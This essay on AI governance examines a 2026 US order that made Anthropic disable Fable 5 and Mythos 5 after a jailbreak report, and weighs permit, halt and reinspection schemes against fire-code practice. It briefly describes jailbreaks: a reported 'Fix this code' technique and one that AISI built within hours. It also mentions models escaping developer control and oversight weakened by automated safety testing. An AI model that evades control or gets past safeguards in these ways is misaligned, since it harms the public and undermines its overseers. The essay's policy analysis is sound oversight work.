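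Bloomberg's *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's demand that Anthropic apply for a licence before exporting either model to any "foreign person", wherever that person was. The letter did not order a complete shutdown, since American citizens and permanent residents could have gone on using both models. But it also covered other foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. It therefore disabled both models for everyone and left its older ones running.

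The government lifted the order in two steps. On June 26 Lutnick let Anthropic's foreign employees and a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that he reserved the right to change the list "at any time". On June 30 the government lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

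### Two accounts of one jailbreak

David Sacks, a White House adviser, said the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw Fable 5, and that Amodei had refused. Sacks called the export control a reluctant step that the government wanted to reverse once Anthropic patched the model (Tom's Hardware, *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak*). A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that a quick fix or pause would have prevented the affair.

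Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes a much smaller problem. The company had seen the technique find a few minor, known software flaws, which it said other public models could find without any jailbreak. Anthropic asked Katie Moussouris, who runs the firm Luta Security, to review Amazon's report. According to Fortune (2026), the technique she described amounted to three words, "Fix this code".

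Anthropic's later tests support its account of this finding. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) names three less capable models that found the same flaws, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7. Amazon's researchers had also got Fable 5 to write code that exploited one flaw, and every model Anthropic tested could do that too, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but others could repeat the tests fairly easily.

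On June 9 a researcher at the UK AI Security Institute wrote that his team had built a jailbreak for Fable 5 within hours that drew malicious answers to single questions. After two more days, it also worked for some multi-step attacks. This sounds more serious than Amazon's finding, though Wheatley (2026), in *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models*, could not establish whether it influenced the order. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) relays a report that officials suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used Amazon's technique. Anthropic said the White House never raised Chinese access with it.

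The role of the government's own technical experts is unclear. At a House hearing in July, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the department's export control bureau, said the order rested on "our evaluation of the risks" and not on a phone call. S&P Global (2026) reports that when a member asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, Kessler pointed to the department's testing office, CAISI. He also said that the State, Defense and Energy departments had not reviewed the order because the law didn't require them to.

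According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested the safeguards in place before and after the order and agreed that both sets were extraordinarily strong. If so, the office with the most relevant expertise thought well of safeguards that the department had treated as inadequate. CAISI may have had other concerns that it could not publish, but a halt based on a technical danger should come with a technical finding, even if parts of it stay classified.

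### An export law applied to a chatbot

The Bureau of Industry and Security, which Kessler heads, can privately send a company an "is informed" letter to tell it that it needs a licence for a particular kind of export. These letters take effect at once, without public comment. The bureau has used them fairly often to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) calls the breadth of the Anthropic order unprecedented.

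Lutnick cited two legal grounds. A 2018 statute allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A regulation lets the bureau require a licence when an item might reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) finds no precedent for using these grounds against every foreign person in the world.

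The legal dispute is about whether a foreigner who prompts a model and reads the reply has received an export. Giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can legally count as an export. But a Fable 5 user never receives the model's parameters, and in opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 the bureau itself took the view that remote use of cloud software was not an export. In January the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that members thought the existing law didn't cover it.

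Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, thinks the government's legal theory is plausible, because the rules define technology to include information needed to develop or use controlled items. An answer that helped someone build a cyberweapon might count as technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* replies that the order targeted the models, not their answers. The government could also argue that foreigners can train a rival model on Fable 5's answers, which would give them part of its technology. The existing rules weaken this argument, because they let foreigners in the United States receive compiled software even though an expert can laboriously reconstruct the source code from it.

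An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on June 23. The government lifted the controls a week later, so a court may never settle the matter.

Because the order relied on an export law, it would have let Americans keep using the model, even though a jailbreak works equally well for American and foreign criminals. It affected Americans only because Anthropic couldn't separate them from other users.

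### What a fire official would have had to write down

A stop-work order from a Seattle fire official is also sudden and leaves a lot to one person's judgement. The table compares it with the June directive.

| | Seattle stop-work order | June 2026 directive |
|---|---|---|
| Published rule | The fire code, with a further power to stop anything dangerous | Export rules, with no published test for a dangerous model |
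| Stated violation | The order gives the reason | The letter gave no specific reason |
| Path to correction | The order gives the conditions for resuming | Anthropic could apply for a licence, and officials negotiated the rest |
| Appeal | The fire code's ordinary appeals exclude it, so the recipient would probably need a court | A customer sued in federal court |

The fire code's main advantage is that it makes the official write down what is wrong and what would fix it. Its appeals process is not a model of fairness, and it isn't especially fast. When Seattle suspends a permit in an emergency, the full appeal can take 15 business days, slightly longer than Fable 5 was unavailable.

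Four members of the House, two from each party, asked Lutnick for that information on June 18. In a letter published by Rep. Liccardo's office, they asked what evidence the department had, whether Anthropic had a chance to fix the fault, and what would get the order lifted. They also asked whether officials had judged every model by the same standard, including open-weight models that anyone could still download. A competent fire official's order would have included the evidence for it and the conditions for lifting it.

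Fire officials also normally inspect before they act. If a rival club complained about the fabric on a ceiling, an inspector would visit and examine it. In June, companies complained and an order followed within a day. Kessler says an evaluation took place in between, but without a published finding nobody outside the government can tell how thorough it was.

The terms of Fable 5's return were only partly public. Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and says it blocks Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time. The classifier also blocks harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to new models, faster reports of serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. Axios could not establish what had changed to address the department's stated concern about access by foreigners (*Trump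 administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5*, 2026).

Other developers noticed, and in late June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small set of approved customers because the government had asked it to. Kessler told the House that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they didn't follow the voluntary review. The review is much less voluntary because the same department can cut off most of the world's access to a model by letter.

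### Four other ways to arrange the power

Lawmakers, companies and advocates have since proposed rules for halting a model, and the European Union already has some. The table compares these rules with the June directive.

| | Who decides | Trigger | Who must prove the case | Speed | Check on the decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June directive | The Commerce Secretary | A risk of military intelligence use | The developer must apply for a licence | Immediate | Federal court |
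| Senate draft | The federal government | A model that officials judge unsafe | Developers may have to show reasonable precautions | No published text | Federal court |
| Anthropic's draft bill | A federal judge, when the Commerce Department asks | A foreseeable, imminent catastrophe from one of three causes | The Commerce Department | An evaluator's report within 72 hours, then a court case | The judge rules before the halt |
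| ARI's emergency order | The regulator | A severe, imminent danger that the standards did not foresee | The government | Immediate | The order lapses after 72 hours unless the government goes to court |
| EU AI Act | The European Commission | A measure that is "necessary and appropriate" | The Commission | No fixed deadline | The EU's courts |

The Senate draft is the vaguest. The senators negotiating it wanted developers to design their products to prevent catastrophes, and Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) says the Commerce Secretary might get the power to demand proof of reasonable precautions, which would put much of the burden on the developer. A company could challenge a blocked release in federal court, but Stan found that the negotiators had not agreed how much power the government should have. In late September Senator Ted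 Cruz, who chairs the responsible committee, told Everett and Gold that it could not take up a bill until after the November election.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, December 4, 2026) describes three serious bills in Congress that would go further: the MONITOR Act, a revised FRONTIER Act and the SAFE AI Act, which is still a discussion draft. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to have advanced models tested, and would let the government block dangerous ones. The MONITOR Act would also create a release permit, since a developer would need approval before every release of an advanced model. None of the bills has become law.

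Anthropic's draft bill is narrower. The company showed the bill to lawmakers privately, according to Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026), which relies on reporting by Politico. Independent evaluators, whom the developers could pay, would periodically assess developers and their models. The Commerce Department could ask a federal judge to suspend a model if it posed a "foreseeable, imminent risk" of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evaded its developer's control. An evaluator that found such a risk would have 72 hours to tell the department. No other federal department could suspend a model.

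Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) wants the emergency order it proposes to be used as little as possible. Its fictional scenario allows the order for dangers the standards did not foresee and, in rare cases, when a developer flagrantly ignores its own framework or a model escapes control. This is an advocacy group's plan, though the December bills share its basic idea of government testing backed by a power to block.

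Article 93 of the European Union's AI Act (2024) already lets the European Commission require the developer of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it. The Commission may first open a "structured dialogue" with the developer, and it can make the developer's promises binding. A developer that ignores the Commission risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under the Act's timetable, these powers took effect on August 2, 2026.

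Article 93's wording gives the Commission wide discretion. The Commission can demand new safeguards against a systemic risk only if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern", but the article sets no such test for withdrawal, the harsher measure. If a developer challenged a withdrawal in court, the Commission would presumably have to show that it was proportionate, but developers can't tell much from the published rule alone about when to expect one.

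### Does an imminence test come too late?

The draft's figure of 50 deaths applies to a forecast, so the government could act before anyone died. Critics who accused Anthropic of letting technology companies decide how many deaths are acceptable therefore partly misread it. The word "imminent" is more open to criticism.

Suppose evaluators find that a new model greatly improves an amateur's chance of making a dangerous virus. Nobody is known to be trying, and an attacker who started on release day might need a year. A judge could reasonably find the danger grave but not imminent and refuse to order a halt. By the time the attacker is nearly ready, switching off the model would achieve very little, because the attacker would already have the instructions.

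The department could learn of a danger long after it first appears, because under Anthropic's draft the 72 hours begin only when the evaluator finishes the assessment. If an assessment takes 30 days and the worrying result comes on day 3, the department might not hear about it until day 33. Going to a judge need not add much delay, since American courts can grant a temporary restraining order within a day when waiting would cause irreparable harm.

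Under the Seattle fire code, an official can suspend a permit without notice if a hazard is imminent, and can revoke one with notice even when no disaster is near. Anthropic's draft, by contrast, would require an imminent danger and make the government wait for a judge's decision. The company's public framework from June was less strict and would let an agency act on a significant risk of catastrophe.

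The longer a halt lasts, the more proof it should also require. Suppose, using invented figures, that switching off a popular model costs its users $50 million a day, and that the halt would prevent a $1 billion disaster if one is coming. A three-day halt costs $150 million, so it is worth ordering if the chance of disaster is above 15 percent. An 18-day halt costs $900 million, so the chance must be above 90 percent. For a $100 billion disaster, these thresholds fall to 0.15 percent and 0.9 percent. A short order that expires by itself can therefore rest on much weaker evidence than an open-ended one. This is the best argument for ARI's 72-hour limit, provided that officials can't simply renew the order every three days.

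The case for a demanding test is that governments can misuse a halt power, and the June order gave people reason to worry. Earlier in the year Anthropic had refused contract terms that would have let the Pentagon use its models for "all lawful purposes", and the government had labelled the company a supply chain risk. Anthropic was fighting that label in court when the order arrived. The order came with no stated reason, so people had to guess at the motive. Sacks denied any connection to the dispute. But Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order, and Dean Ball, the former Trump adviser who proposed private certification, said he couldn't tell whether it was an attack on Anthropic or extreme caution about national security.

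Some supporters of AI oversight objected too. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* calls export control the administration's "least answerable instrument". R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* asks whether the government can now shut down an AI company whenever someone reports a vulnerability. The next developer might tell officials less, and a tester might hesitate to report a flaw if the report could take away a product that hospitals use. Fire codes reduce this problem by starting most cases with a notice and a deadline for repairs.

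An imminence test would probably have stopped the June order, because officials would have struggled to persuade a judge that a flaw-finding technique available in much weaker models was about to kill 50 people. It might also stop a justified order. For example, GPT-6.2 Astra's success on the UK institute's hardest test network is strong evidence of a dangerous ability but only weak evidence that an attack is imminent.

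A published measure of severity would guard against arbitrary orders without requiring officials to wait. Anthropic is drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would rate a cyber jailbreak on a five-level scale from CJS-0 to CJS-4, according to SecurityBrief UK, using four measures:

- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
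- how little work it takes to turn into a real attack
- how easily other people can find it.

Amazon's technique would score low on the first measure, because weaker models could do the same things. It would probably score high on the last, because anyone might type "Fix this code". A regulator would have to decide how to combine the scores, and letting the companies set the weights would be a mistake. But an official who had to publish the rating could not easily halt one company's model for a fault that another company's model also had.

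### Switching off a hosted model

A halt takes effect quickly when a model runs on computers that its developer controls. Anthropic disabled Fable 5 less than five hours after the letter arrived. AsiaOne's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access* (2026) reports that Amazon's cloud service, which also offered the models, had to cut off its own customers and did so the same night at Anthropic's request.

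That speed harmed the people who depended on the model. A British member of parliament said hospitals, companies and researchers in the UK had been using Fable 5. Some users were defenders looking for flaws in their own systems, so the halt may have made some networks less safe while it lasted. Politicians in France and Britain took the episode as a reason to stop relying on American AI. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warns that some businesses may not know which of their tools use a particular model, especially if the software switches to the newest model automatically.

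Customers could fall back on Claude Opus 4.8, and Fable 5 had been out for only three days, so few businesses can have come to rely on it completely. A halt a year after release would do more harm, so officials might hesitate to stop a model that had become part of hospital software across the country. Fire officials face the same pressure when closing a building would make its residents homeless.

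A halt would be less disruptive if the developer could switch off only part of its service. Anthropic had to disable everything because it couldn't sort users by nationality. Access then returned in stages, starting with organisations that defend critical infrastructure. A release permit could require the developer to show beforehand that it can suspend one function or one group of users, much as a petrol station needs a switch that stops the pumps without closing the shop. Similarly, the new classifier sends a blocked request to Opus 4.8 and lets the rest of the conversation continue.

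Even a fast halt can't take back an answer that a user has saved, or stop someone who has stolen the model's parameters from running it. A permit office that relied on switching a model off would first have to check how well the developer guards the parameters.

### Copies that nobody can recall

No government can recall an open-weight model. It can order the developer to take down the official download page and cloud companies to stop running the model for customers, which would inconvenience casual users. But if 100,000 people have downloaded the parameters and 99 percent of them obey an order to delete them, 1,000 people will still have copies and can make more. The people who ignore the order will include those it was meant to stop.

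A foreign developer ordered to halt a release may not even have to take down the download page. According to Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), export controls won't keep frontier AI from spreading, but the United States could still regulate AI better at home. While Fable 5 was offline, Chinese companies were releasing open-weight models that rivalled Claude Opus 4.8. The commentator adakonig argues in *The Wrong Lever* that an off-switch works only on models whose developers comply, and that using it drives people towards other models. Customers do have that incentive, but it is too early to know how many have switched because of it.

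The decision to publish an open-weight model is the last one a regulator can influence. Wrongly approving a hosted model may lead to a few days of harm and a difficult shutdown, but publication can't be reversed. It makes sense to require more evidence before publication than before hosted release, and to test the model with its safeguards removed, because someone who downloads it can remove them. A developer could also host the model for several months before publishing its parameters, which would give officials time to halt it and outside researchers time to find what the first inspection missed.

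Stricter rules for open-weight models would do less good where a similar model is already public. Holding back an American model that can do no more than Kimi K2.7 would prevent almost no harm, since criminals could use Kimi. Before refusing a release, the permit office would need to establish what the new model adds to what public models can already do. If it adds a lot, the office should settle its doubts before publication, because a halt order won't help once the weights are public.

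## When an approved model needs inspecting again

A developer can keep changing a hosted model for as long as customers use it. The version they use in September may be quite different from the one officials tested in June, so a release permit needs to specify which changes require a new inspection.

Under fire law, a building whose use changes has to meet the rules for its new use. A warehouse that becomes a nightclub must follow the nightclub rules even if the structure hasn't changed, because there may now be 300 people inside who need to get out quickly.

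### Which changes should count

A model can become more dangerous while its parameters stay the same, just as a building can while its walls stay the same. ARI's *Letter to White House Guidance on Oversight of AI Models* (2026) explains that today's systems get their abilities from a combination of the model, its scaffolding and computing power. ARI used this to argue that officials should review developers instead of single models, but it also means that a developer can make an approved model more capable just by giving it better tools.

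Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, offers a formula for part of this problem. It estimates how much damage a model could do inside its developer if it turned out to have the wrong goals:

score = *C* × *A* × *R*

*C* is the effective computing power used to train the model. *A* and *R* both run from 0 to 1. *A* measures how freely the model can act, compared with the most autonomous system in the industry, and *R* measures how many users and other systems it can affect, compared with the most widely deployed model.

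Suppose a developer trains a model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations and tries it out with a few staff, so that *A* is 0.5, *R* is 0.01 and the score is 10²⁴. The developer then lets the model work unattended for days (*A* = 0.9) and connects it to much of the company's software (*R* = 0.5). The score rises 90-fold to 9 × 10²⁵, although the model's parameters are the same. Mehta would have a government coordinator recalculate the score whenever a model's reach changes.

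Under this formula, if the most widely deployed model doubles its reach, *R* halves for every other model, and so do their scores, even though none of them has become safer. Mehta wants the scale to change with the industry, but a permit office would also need some fixed limits, like those a fire code sets in gallons.

The table gives example triggers for reinspection, and "analogy only" again marks those based only on fire practice. The suggestions about what to test are also examples.

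| Change | What to test again | Support for the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| New tools or better scaffolding | Abilities that the tools could extend, such as hacking | Analogy only, though ARI's letter supplies the reason |
| Further training | A short set of tests, then a full review if the results move | Center for AI Policy's 2024 bill, whose permit covered one final version |
| Weaker safeguards | The safeguards, and whatever they used to block | Ball and Ramakrishnan, who would require a report but not a test |
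| Many more users, or a new kind of user | Safeguards and monitoring | Mehta, for internal use; the 2024 bill, for a new group of users |
| A new role inside the developer | Whether people can still check the model's work | ARI, if the role automates much more research |
| A serious incident | The part that failed | ARI |
| A year since the last inspection | Dangerous abilities, using the best current tools | Analogy only |

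A full review after every change would be unreasonable, since a developer might adjust a hosted model every week. A fire official who hears that a club has moved its bar checks the route to the exit but doesn't repeat the fire test on the wall panels. Deciding what to recheck is hardest after further training, because even a small amount may undo a safeguard. A short test after any training, with a longer one if the scores change, would probably work better than retesting only when the training exceeds a set amount of computing power.

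A yearly check needs a different justification for models than for buildings, because a model doesn't become more capable with age. The reason to check again is that the software around the model improves and testers get better at drawing out what it can do. But an old model matters less once the public can use better ones, so the check could be brief.

Some changes happen outside the developer's control. A customer might connect an approved model to a hospital's medicine orders without telling anyone. A fire permit covers whoever runs the operation, so under fire law the hospital would need one, but most of the AI plans place the duty on the developer. With an open-weight model, officials would have to test likely modifications, including further training on dangerous material, before the model is published.

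### Letting part of a model open first

A fire official can let part of a site open early if that part is already safe. An AI permit could do something similar by limiting who uses a model, what it will do for them and how long the permission lasts. For a model that is very good at finding software flaws, the stages might look like this (the numbers are invented):

1. For 60 days, 100 organisations that defend computer networks use the model. The developer records every request and watches for misuse.
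2. If the records show no serious harm and outside testers can't break the safeguards, the public gets a version that refuses to write attacks.
3. The defenders keep the less restricted version under a permit that ends after six months unless the office renews it.

The first stage would produce more evidence than a laboratory could afford to collect. If 100 organisations each made 500 requests a day, officials would have records of 3 million requests after 60 days. If none of those requests led to a serious failure, the true failure rate for such users would probably be below one in a million, by the same arithmetic as for laboratory trials. Evaluation awareness would also matter less, because the model would be doing real work.

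That reasoning depends on the monitoring catching the failures. The way security teams at banks and power companies use the model also reveals little about what criminals would do with it, so the second stage needs people who are paid to attack the safeguards. The first stage resembles a conditional permit only if officials already have good reason to think that these users can handle the model; otherwise it is an experiment on 100 organisations and everyone connected to them.

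Under ARI's 30-day deadline, a model gets approval by default if the office takes too long. If permits expired automatically, the same delay would cut off a harmless service. A short extension while the office finishes its work would prevent that, but repeated extensions would amount to approval by default again.

### How Anthropic staged its Mythos models

Anthropic has released its Mythos models in stages without a permit system. South China Morning Post's *Anthropic opens powerful Mythos AI model to public* (2026) reports that Anthropic at first limited access to organisations such as the US government because the model could find software vulnerabilities. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that in one of Anthropic's tests, Mythos took 31 minutes to write an exploit for a known flaw in the core of Windows. An attacker with that ability could exploit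 a flaw before most companies had installed the patch. Anthropic said wider access would depend on whether it could build good enough safeguards.

In June, Anthropic widened access by releasing Fable 5, the version of Mythos 5 with heavier safeguards. A permit for the parameters alone would have covered both. To distinguish them, a permit would also have to specify the safeguards and the users.

The government then added its own stage when it began to relax its June directive. More than 100 companies and institutions got Mythos 5 back first, according to ChinaTechNews' *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 returns as US clears access* (2026), while the public waited for Fable 5.

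Anthropic has kept the two tiers since then. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that by September anyone could use Fable 5.1, but only vetted partners in fields such as cybersecurity and life sciences could use Mythos 5.1. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* invites security teams and life scientists to apply for access to the next version. The company has also extended Project Glasswing, its programme for defenders, to about 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries.

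This is an attempt to match access to danger, and OpenAI does something similar with its own models for cyber work. But the developer judges when its safeguards are good enough for the next stage. In June, Anthropic's Dianne Penn said there was no clear timeline for a broader programme of vetted access. An outside test before the public release might have been useful, since a team at AISI built a jailbreak for Fable 5 within hours. Under a conditional permit, an official would publish the conditions for each stage and check that the developer had met them before the stage began.

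### Quarterly reports and four-day notices

Outsiders can easily miss a change in how a developer uses a model internally. A model that helps engineers write code in January could be choosing experiments and testing its successor by June without any customer noticing. Americans for Responsible Innovation therefore proposes requiring developers to report on automated research every quarter, an idea it borrows from the reports that publicly traded American companies file with the Securities and Exchange Commission.

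The reports would cover preparing training data, designing algorithms, running experiments, and testing for safety. For each kind of work, the developer would give figures an examiner can audit, such as the share of computing power that goes to autonomous work. It would also report what share of the AI's output people review, and whether they can step in before other teams rely on that output. The resident examiners would make their own estimates every quarter, and a large gap between their estimates and the developer's figures would show that at least one set was wrong.

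The developer must file a notice within four business days of discovering a material change in automation between reports. In Americans for Responsible Innovation's fictional account, Unicorn AI hands much of its testing to a new system of AI agents. The autonomous share of that work rises by more than 40 percent, and human review falls. Unicorn files the notice, and the chief examiner plans to check whether the reported review rate is accurate.

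The example is a good one, because a developer that automates its own safety tests also weakens the evidence behind its next application. But ARI requires only a notice, so Unicorn may start using the new system before anyone outside the company has examined it, unless the change crosses a limit in Unicorn's own safety framework. Fire law is stricter and requires owners to get approval before they change a building's use. A permit office could likewise require approval for the most serious change, in which AI takes over the tests that the office relies on, and accept notices for the rest.

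ARI would leave the measurement rules to the regulator, and much depends on how the regulator defines "material". A 10-point rise in automation may matter little in data cleaning but a lot in safety testing. ARI would penalise developers for knowingly false statements but never for a truthful disclosure alone, which gives them less reason to hide a change.

Some evidence suggests that such changes already matter. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's assessment of Anthropic. METR found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution to research probably caused more than half of the acceleration.

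### Ten doublings in one code cycle

The International Code Council publishes a new fire code every three years, but a rule for a new hazard can take much longer. The council's *2015 International Fire Code* (2014) lists January 11, 2016, as the deadline for most proposed changes to the 2018 edition. Someone who noticed a hazard that February would have had to wait for the 2021 edition. Seattle published its version of that edition in 2024, eight years after the discovery.

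Kinniment and colleagues reported in November 2026 that AI time horizons, the length of tasks that models have an even chance of completing, were doubling about every 3.6 months. Fire codes are revised every three years. If the trend held, time horizons would grow about 1,000-fold between editions, and a 27-hour time horizon would become one of about 14 years of one person's work.

Nobody should treat that as a forecast, but the growth rate seems fairly solid. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long people take on each task and found that doubling times changed by less than 10 percent. Doubling times 10 percent longer or shorter would make the three-year growth roughly 550-fold or 2,200-fold. The time horizons were less certain, and a systematic error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3. At METR's rate,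 even an error that large would change when models reached a given level by only about four months. ErnestScribbler couldn't test one possible bias, that METR may have used more skilled people to time the harder tasks.

The meaning of a thousandfold increase is less clear. The uneven stretch of the scale that Fithian identifies lies between 2 and 30 minutes, well below where the best models are now, so it gives little reason to discount future growth. But the measure covers tasks with checkable answers, and Newsroom America reports that models are still weaker at tasks that call for judgement, so a model that can write software for 14 years isn't necessarily a thousand times as dangerous as one that can do it for 27 hours.

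The table applies the same growth rate to shorter delays.

| Delay | Length | Growth in time horizons meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| ARI's notice of material change | Four business days | About 4 percent |
| ARI's government test | 30 days | 21 percent |
| ARI's deadline for revised frameworks | 60 days | 46 percent |
| The gap between ARI's regular reports | Three months | 78 percent |
| AISI's work on its hardest cyber test | Five months | 2.6-fold |
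| Mehta's scheduled review of reporting rules | One year | Tenfold |
| A new edition of the International Fire Code | Three years | About a thousandfold |

Some parts of a permit system don't have to change this fast. The warrant rule from 1967 still works because it doesn't depend on what is inside the building. Rules on notice, access and appeals could probably last for years in an AI law too. The tests and passing thresholds can't last that long, so writing them into a statute would be a mistake.

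### Fire marshals in AI data centres

Fire officials already have to inspect AI data centres with equipment newer than their codes. Goodyear, Arizona, a suburb of Phoenix, has at least 30 data centres at various stages of completion, most of them begun in the last few years. NFPA's *The Data Center Boom* (2026) describes the work of the city's fire marshal, Michael Brune, whose office reviews designs, issues permits and oversees inspections. His office has to argue about safety with some of the world's richest companies while the equipment in the buildings keeps changing.

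A data centre may hold thousands of servers and large battery systems, and researchers at Texas A&M have analysed the common causes of fires there (Texas A&M, *AI's growing footprint raises fire safety challenges for data centers*, 2026). The firefighters' union says such fires are rare but that crews need special training and help from the engineers on site (IAFF, *Data centers are booming*, 2025). In one survey, 68 percent of fire chiefs expected data centres to change how their departments plan (FireRescue1, *Report examines how fire chiefs are preparing for data center emergencies*, 2026).

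These officials can act before the next edition of the code arrives. Under a code like Seattle's, an official can set a requirement that the code lacks, or make the owner pay for an expert's report. Ordinary inspection still finds faults in new kinds of building, too. Wilkins (2026), in *Fire Marshal Uncovers House of Horrors Lurking Inside Bitcoin-Mining Data Center*, reports that the fire marshal in El Reno, Oklahoma, gave one such site a failing grade for severe safety problems. (It mined Bitcoin and did not run AI, but it was also a building full of hot computers.)

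An AI inspector would have a harder job than the fire marshal, who knows that even a new kind of battery can overheat and that people will need a way out. A new AI model may be dangerous in a way that no earlier model was. The data centre cases still support giving AI officials a general power to demand new tests, because officials would otherwise have nothing to enforce until a new edition of the code came out. The cases also show a drawback of that power, since officials must often learn about the technology from the company they are inspecting.

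### How many testers it would take

The American testing office, CAISI, would have to expand to do this work. It has voluntary agreements to test leading developers' models, but Mehta notes that it has no mandate to require incident reports or enforce anything, and that it has focused since 2025 on demonstrable cyber, biological and chemical risks. That focus might not cover a model's new role inside its developer.

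By a rough calculation, inspecting models again after they change would require a third more inspection teams. Suppose 12 developers each produce three models a year, and each model needs ARI's two 30-day reviews. One team can do about 12 of these 72 reviews a year, so the government would need six teams for each of ARI's five areas of risk, or 30 in total. If later changes to each model trigger two partial inspections of ten days each, the total rises to 40 teams. With five people in each team, that is 200 specialists, in addition to 120 to 144 resident examiners.

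Three models a year is not an extravagant assumption, since Anthropic released Fable 5.1 less than three months after Fable 5.

Money is probably the easier part. If each of these people cost $400,000 a year, including equipment and overheads, the whole staff would cost about $130 million, or $11 million per developer. A company spending billions could easily afford this, but a flat fee would equal 11 percent of the training budget of a developer just above ARI's $100 million threshold. A fee proportional to training costs would be fairer and would give the largest companies less of an advantage. ARI already wants developers to pay private testers through a fund that the regulator runs, so that no tester depends on pleasing a customer. The same fund could pay for government inspections.

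However, fees can't solve a shortage of experts, and Americans for Responsible Innovation would eventually share the work with private testers. The July 2026 text of *The Frontier Act*, a U.S. House bill, similarly provides for licensed private bodies to assess the largest developers' safety frameworks.

Updating standards faster would also help, because 200 good testers using last year's tests would still miss things. CSIS finds that American state bills and foreign rules often require developers to keep their safety frameworks up to date, but developers write those frameworks themselves. ARI would have the regulator revise the federal minimum on a fixed cycle. Mehta suggests reviewing the reporting rules at least once a year, with emergency revisions in between, and adjusting safeguards using data from the past few weeks or quarters. But hasty standards contain more mistakes, and the fire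 code's slow hearings give builders, manufacturers and officials time to find them. ARI would also forbid any new standard from lowering the public's margin of safety, so a needlessly strict rule could be difficult to undo.

Resident examiners are the best way to avoid missing changes, since they would often hear about a new tool or role before the developer filed anything. They can't replace outside testers, and they may grow too sympathetic to the people they see every day. To reduce that risk, ARI would rotate the teams and restrict job moves between the government and the companies.

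A trial could show whether these measures are enough. With the agreement of a few senior managers, a developer could make 20 harmless changes that the rules require it to report, and wait a month before reporting them. If the examiners noticed 18 of the changes, the system would be working well inside that company, but if they noticed only four, officials would be relying almost entirely on the developer's honesty. The office could also publish how long it takes to inspect a changed model, and how many of its tests the newest models still fail. If inspections typically took a month, time horizons would grow by about a fifth in the meantime, which seems tolerable, but if they took a year, time horizons would grow tenfold.

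The most useful figure would be the number of reviews that ran out of time. If one review in five reached ARI's 30-day limit before the testers had finished, a fifth of the approvals would have been granted without a completed review.
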